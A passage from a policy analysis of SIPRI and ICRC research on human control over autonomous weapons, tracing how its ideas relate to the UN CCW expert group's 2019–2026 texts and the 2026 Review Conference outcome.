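The extra person is a safety officer. One drone with one payload needs three people, and four drones with two payloads apiece need 13 (4 + 8 + 1). A single operator supervised all 13 boats in the American test described in SIPRI's 2017 study. If each boat carried one payload, the rule would require 27 people.

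Few armed forces would accept such numbers, because they value autonomy partly for saving personnel. Extra supervisors also help only if they have time to act. If a missile is seconds away from a ship, three people supervising the ship's gun could judge the threat no better than one. Boulanin and colleagues therefore treat supervision as one safeguard among several, and suggest that people should keep direct remote control of targeting when there is time.

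### Is existing practice a good model?

Boulanin and colleagues recommend that new rules draw on the way armed forces already use autonomous weapons. Bode and Watts consider that practice a poor standard. They examined 28 air defence systems and found that reported reaction times for several close-range weapons were around six seconds, too short for anyone to think about a target. These weapons have narrow target profiles and operate in controlled surroundings, so in theory they do well on two of the three kinds of control. Bode and Watts argue that states have quietly come to accept a role for operators in which they have almost nothing to do until something goes wrong, and are then given an impossible task.

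They also show that a legal requirement may change little. Since 1987, American law has required an "affirmative human decision" before ballistic missile defences use lethal force, but nobody has defined the phrase. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked on the Patriot for years, thinks that in practice it means little more than "a warm body" at the controls.

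Bode and Watts want the law to require that operators understand how the weapon selects targets, understand the situation around it and are able to question its choices. They consider control through human–machine interaction decisive. But they chose prominent disasters for their case studies, which cannot show how often supervision works. In two of these, the destruction of airliners over Ukraine in 2014 and Iran in 2020, it is unclear whether the weapon was in automatic mode. Their conditions would also be very hard to meet for a gun that must fire within six seconds, so states would have to give up such guns, exempt them or weaken the conditions. They make a stronger case that the presence of an operator is weak evidence of control.

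### Better machines, the law and human dignity

Another objection is that users will need to exercise less control during an attack as weapons become more sophisticated. Some experts at the Stockholm workshop saw the limits on autonomy as technical and thought engineers might one day solve all three legal challenges. Others replied that IHL places its duties on people, who must make the judgements however good the machine is. Both groups could accept the three kinds of control, but the first saw them as a response to current limitations and the second saw them as permanent.

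Part of the 2020 report's argument is out of date. Boulanin and colleagues illustrated the limits of computer vision with a photograph of Barack Obama playing a prank, which software could not interpret in 2012. AI models can now explain pictures like that. Better vision may well reduce mistaken identifications, but the user still launches the weapon without knowing what it will find. The objection therefore depends on whether the law allows a machine to make the judgement in the user's place.

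In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, the result of a one-year SIPRI project, Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) concluded that existing law already sets three conditions for using an autonomous weapon. The user must be able to foresee whether the weapon's effects would be unlawful, and to operate it in line with the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. It must also be possible to trace what the weapon did back to particular people, because otherwise nobody could be held responsible for a violation. This last condition has no direct counterpart in the two-part test of 2020, which covers what the user knows and does before and during the attack.

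They found no general answer in IHL to how much human involvement these conditions require. States that see the law as concerned with effects can accept any mix of people and machines that produces lawful results. Russia, for example, argued that autonomous weapons remove the risk of operators' mistakes and so make unintended attacks on civilians less likely. Other states, including Switzerland, read the law as requiring people to make the evaluations themselves. The 2020 test calls for certainty about effects, which fits both readings, and for human judgement and intent in each attack, which is binding law only on the second reading. On the first, a reliable enough loitering weapon could lawfully search for vehicles near a town without a supervisor.

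The process-driven objection remains even if a weapon never makes a mistake. Fences, time limits and an off switch make an attack safer, but a sensor reading still determines who dies. Human Rights Watch, a member of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, bases a legal argument on this objection. It invokes the Martens Clause, an old provision of IHL under which people remain protected by "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no treaty covers a case. Critics reply that a weapon without emotions may be more precise and so more humane, and that the public does not share one conscience. The first reply concerns results, so it does not answer an objection about process. The second is a stronger reply to the legal argument, but not to the moral one.

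The 2020 framework partly meets the objection. It allows for a ban on human targets, and Boulanin and colleagues expected weapons aimed at people to need live human supervision or direct control in all circumstances. They left states to decide whether ethics requires more, and the ICRC took a firmer position in 2021. But a ban on human targets would not fully meet the objection, because a weapon programmed to destroy tanks also kills the people inside them.

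## How the research was used in the Geneva talks

SIPRI's 2017 study ended with eight recommendations to the newly formed GGE. By September 2026 the GGE had agreed on a text containing several of the ideas in SIPRI's reports. Most of those ideas were circulating among the diplomats, or in the ICRC's papers, before SIPRI published them, so they cannot simply be credited to SIPRI.

### SIPRI and the ICRC at the talks

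In the preface to the 2020 report, SIPRI's director Dan Smith wrote that SIPRI and the ICRC had followed the CCW talks closely from the outset and contributed analyses to them. The ICRC submits working papers to the GGE and argues over the wording of its texts, while SIPRI supplies research and organises side events that delegates can attend outside the formal sessions. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, lists a SIPRI side event from 3 March 2026 on how armed forces can build the conditions for lawful use into the way they buy autonomous weapons.

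The closest known contact between the research and the talks was the Stockholm workshop in June 2019. Boulanin and colleagues thank the participants by name, including Richard Moyes of Article 36 and Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski, the diplomat from North Macedonia who chaired the GGE that year. The workshop took place between the GGE's two 2019 sessions. At the second, in August, the GGE affirmed 11 guiding principles, ten of them from a 2018 list. The new one was that human–machine interaction, at whatever stage of a weapon's life, should ensure that the weapon's use complies with international law.

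The workshop is the most obvious evidence that SIPRI influenced the GGE, but the group had already discussed human–machine interaction at length in 2018, so its chair almost certainly knew the subject was important before the workshop.

### What became of the eight recommendations

| What Boulanin and Verbruggen recommended in 2017 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Discuss "autonomy in weapon systems" instead of LAWS as a category | The GGE kept LAWS in its name, mandates and texts |
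| Stop concentrating on "full" autonomy and ask how autonomy changes human control | The GGE made human control a central subject |
| Look beyond targeting, at swarms and intelligence processing | The GGE's draft rules stayed with targeting |
| Demystify machine learning | The drafts came to cover biased data and systems that learn during use |
| Use case studies | States described their own practice; a UN catalogue of scenarios came in 2026 |
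| Exchange experience with civilian industry | The ICRC brought civilian experience to the group in 2019 |
| Protect civilian innovation | One of the 11 principles covers peaceful uses of the technology |
| Look for ways to stop non-state groups turning civilian technology into weapons | Another principle covers the risk of terrorists acquiring such weapons |

The second recommendation seems to have been the most successful. In August 2018 the GGE listed the phases at which people can exercise control over a weapon: political direction before development, research and development, testing and certification, deployment and training, use and abort, and assessment afterwards. This was the kind of discussion SIPRI had asked for. But eighteen states had welcomed meaningful human control by 2016, so the debate was already moving in the direction SIPRI recommended.

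The list did not settle how much control must remain during the attack itself. In 2019 the GGE reported agreement on the importance of the "human element" but said it still had to clarify the type and degree of interaction required. This conclusion in turn influenced SIPRI's research. Boulanin and colleagues cited it in 2020 and set out to clarify what the GGE had left open.

The GGE did not follow the advice to drop LAWS as its frame, but it adopted much of the reasoning behind that advice. The 18 December 2025 draft of the GGE's *Rolling text* defines a LAWS as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention in those tasks. This functional definition is close to the ICRC's. It covers a Phalanx in automatic mode, even though people set the gun's parameters beforehand, and it leaves out the British idea of a machine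 that understands intent.

The recommendation to look beyond targeting had the least effect. The December draft contains nothing on swarms or the processing of intelligence. The group may have been wise to leave them out, since it was already struggling to agree on weapons that select targets. But the final definition of September 2026 also excludes any case in which the person planning or carrying out an attack decides on the specific target and the moment. The definition would not cover software that recommends targets to an officer, who then chooses one. SIPRI's worry about intelligence processing, which the ICRC had also raised in 2019, applies to such software.

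Case studies came slowly. The United Kingdom in 2018 and Australia in 2019 submitted papers on their own systems of control. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis* (Lopez Conte, 2026), from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), is the most direct answer to SIPRI's request. It catalogues realistic situations in which armed forces might use LAWS for targeting. It appeared in June 2026, when the draft was nearly complete and the GGE's last session under its mandate was less than three months away.

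The last two recommendations match the 2019 principles on almost every point. Here too the diplomats had raised the issue first, at least on civilian innovation, where delegations' concerns had prompted SIPRI's 2016 paper.

### Where the three kinds of control came from

The ICRC had already put the main components of the 2020 scheme before the GGE in its 2019 paper, *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics*. The paper drew on a June 2018 meeting that the ICRC held with independent experts on autonomy, AI and robotics to learn from civilian machines such as autopilots, industrial robots and self-driving cars.

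The paper distinguishes reliability, meaning how often a system fails, from predictability, meaning how it will perform in a particular circumstance. Predictability can mean knowing the process by which the machine works (the narrow sense) or knowing what will result (the broad sense). A landmine is predictable only in the narrow sense, because people know what sets it off but not who will. Machine learning makes systems less predictable in the narrow sense too. To address this, the ICRC proposed limiting a weapon's task, its surroundings, and the time and area in which it operates. It called supervision, intervention and the ability to deactivate the weapon "absolute minimum requirements", though "no panacea".

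Boulanin and colleagues therefore organised limits that the ICRC had already proposed.

In May 2021 the ICRC went further than the joint report and asked states for a treaty. It wanted to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For all other autonomous weapons it proposed limits similar to those in the 2020 report. This combination of bans and limits is known in Geneva as the two-tier approach. SIPRI also took it up, and in 2024 its researcher Laura Bruun set out possible elements of two-tier regulation.

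Part of the list then appeared in the GGE's own documents. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the group asked states in its 2023 report to limit the types of target and the duration and scope of operations. The December 2025 draft has a longer list.

| Limit on | ICRC, 2019 | Boulanin and colleagues, 2020 | ICRC, 2021 | GGE draft, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
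| Targets | The task | Types of target and task | For example, only objects that are military by nature | Types of target; military objects only |
| Time and space | Duration and area | Duration and area | Duration, area and scale | Duration, area and number of attacks |
| Surroundings | The environment | Places without civilians, or measures to keep them out | For example, only places without civilians | A defined perimeter |
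| The operator's role | Supervision, intervention and deactivation | Supervision, and intervention where necessary | Effective supervision, with time to intervene and deactivate | Timely deactivation, "and/or" a self-destruct or similar mechanism |

The two versions are clearly similar, but the GGE's wording in the last row drops live supervision. A state could satisfy it with a timer that destroys the weapon after an hour, without anyone watching the weapon during that time. Elsewhere the draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", but it doesn't list live supervision as a measure. The loitering weapon searching for vehicles near a town would face limits on time and area, but would possibly have no supervisor.

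The draft also prohibits using a LAWS if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited, as required by IHL". This closely resembles the 2020 report's test of reasonable certainty, and the two seem likely to share an origin. That origin could easily be the ICRC, which co-wrote the report and had already been pressing the GGE on predictability in its own name.

The GGE's draft cites no research. A footnote in a delegation's paper would show only that someone had access to the report, and similar wording can come from a shared source. Good evidence of influence would be a passage that changed after a SIPRI briefing, or a diplomat's account of why it changed. The Dutch foreign ministry helped to pay for both reports, and a Dutch ambassador, Robert in den Bosch, later wrote the GGE's drafts, but this only suggests influence. The ICRC would probably have brought the same limits to the GGE without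 SIPRI. SIPRI most plausibly made the limits easier to use by explaining how they work together and testing them on military missions.

### From the rolling text to the report of September 2026

In den Bosch chaired the GGE from 2024 to 2026 under a mandate to formulate "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The group was to write the contents of a possible agreement without deciding whether it would be a treaty. He gave delegations a "rolling text" in 2024 and revised it over 30 days of formal meetings across three years. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 states that the text was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 states supported that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

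The December 2025 draft outwardly followed the two-tier approach, with a few prohibitions and then rules for the remaining weapons. The prohibitions were modest because they covered attacks on civilians and inherently indiscriminate weapons, which are already unlawful whether or not the weapon is autonomous. The draft did not expressly ban targeting people, though one of its measures would restrict LAWS to military objects.

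The text became weaker at the end. In August 2026 the ICRC (2026) urged delegations to preserve both the definition and the prohibitions. On 3 September, with a day and a half left, In den Bosch removed a paragraph on manufacturing and other matters. The December version of that paragraph had told states to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring LAWS that nobody could use lawfully. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine transcript of the 3 September meeting, In den Bosch explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening obligations that states already had. Switzerland called the remaining text a minimum basis and wanted to keep the two-tier logic.

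The GGE adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. Under the report, states are to operate LAWS under responsible human command, limit targets, duration and area appropriately, and make deactivation possible where feasible. The group, which met for two weeks a year, had agreed on a definition, something France and the United States had thought premature or impossible in 2014. The ICRC nevertheless found that the group had mostly confirmed general principles of existing law. A ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons had wide support, but the final text did not include it.

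Delegations also read the agreed words differently. According to the United Nations transcript of the adoption, Türkiye stated that "control" and "human judgment" create no legal standard beyond existing IHL and do not require constant direct control over a weapon. Days later, Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch wrote in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report understated the progress made but was still enough to start negotiating.

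### Treaty, guidelines or neither

The next decision was due at the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the committee on the subject, proposed a slower timetable with a draft in 2028.

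The United States preferred a non-binding document, which governments could update as technology changes and apply without waiting for ratification. It argued that autonomy, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. It asked for five years, with a first version by the end of 2029.

Russia went further at the preparatory meeting in September, which is transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Its delegate saw no convincing argument for any additional restrictions. He accepted that human control helps to ensure compliance with the law, but wanted each state to decide the form of that control.

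The 2020 report is little help in choosing between the American position and that of the seven. Boulanin and colleagues wrote that human control should guide any agreed limits, "whether new rules, standards or best practices", so either a treaty or a set of guidelines could follow their advice. They did want states to agree on limits internationally, which is hard to reconcile with Russia's position.

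On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to call on the CCW's parties to move to negotiations. Russia, the United States, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. The General Assembly decides by majority, but the CCW works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision there.

Magnus Løvold, whose newsletter favours a treaty, described the conference's last night in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). He writes that supporters of a treaty kept making concessions until, at about two in the morning on 21 November, the screen showed a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and "prohibitions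 and restrictions" had been removed.

The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports the terms of the CCW's final document in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). The parties endorsed the September elements and told the GGE to turn them into an instrument specifying how IHL applies to LAWS and how states should implement it. The group will meet for ten days a year, starting on 1 March 2027, and report in 2028. It must also consider whether the law needs further development and recommend whether the parties should adopt the result as a binding protocol.

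That goes further than the previous mandate, which asked only for elements. The ICRC called it a missed opportunity, and Løvold concluded that states serious about a treaty would have to pursue one outside the CCW. They could do so without Russia's consent, but the treaty would bind only the states that joined it. 日本時事新聞 pointed out that this could leave Japan bound by limits that did not apply to neighbouring countries' weapons.
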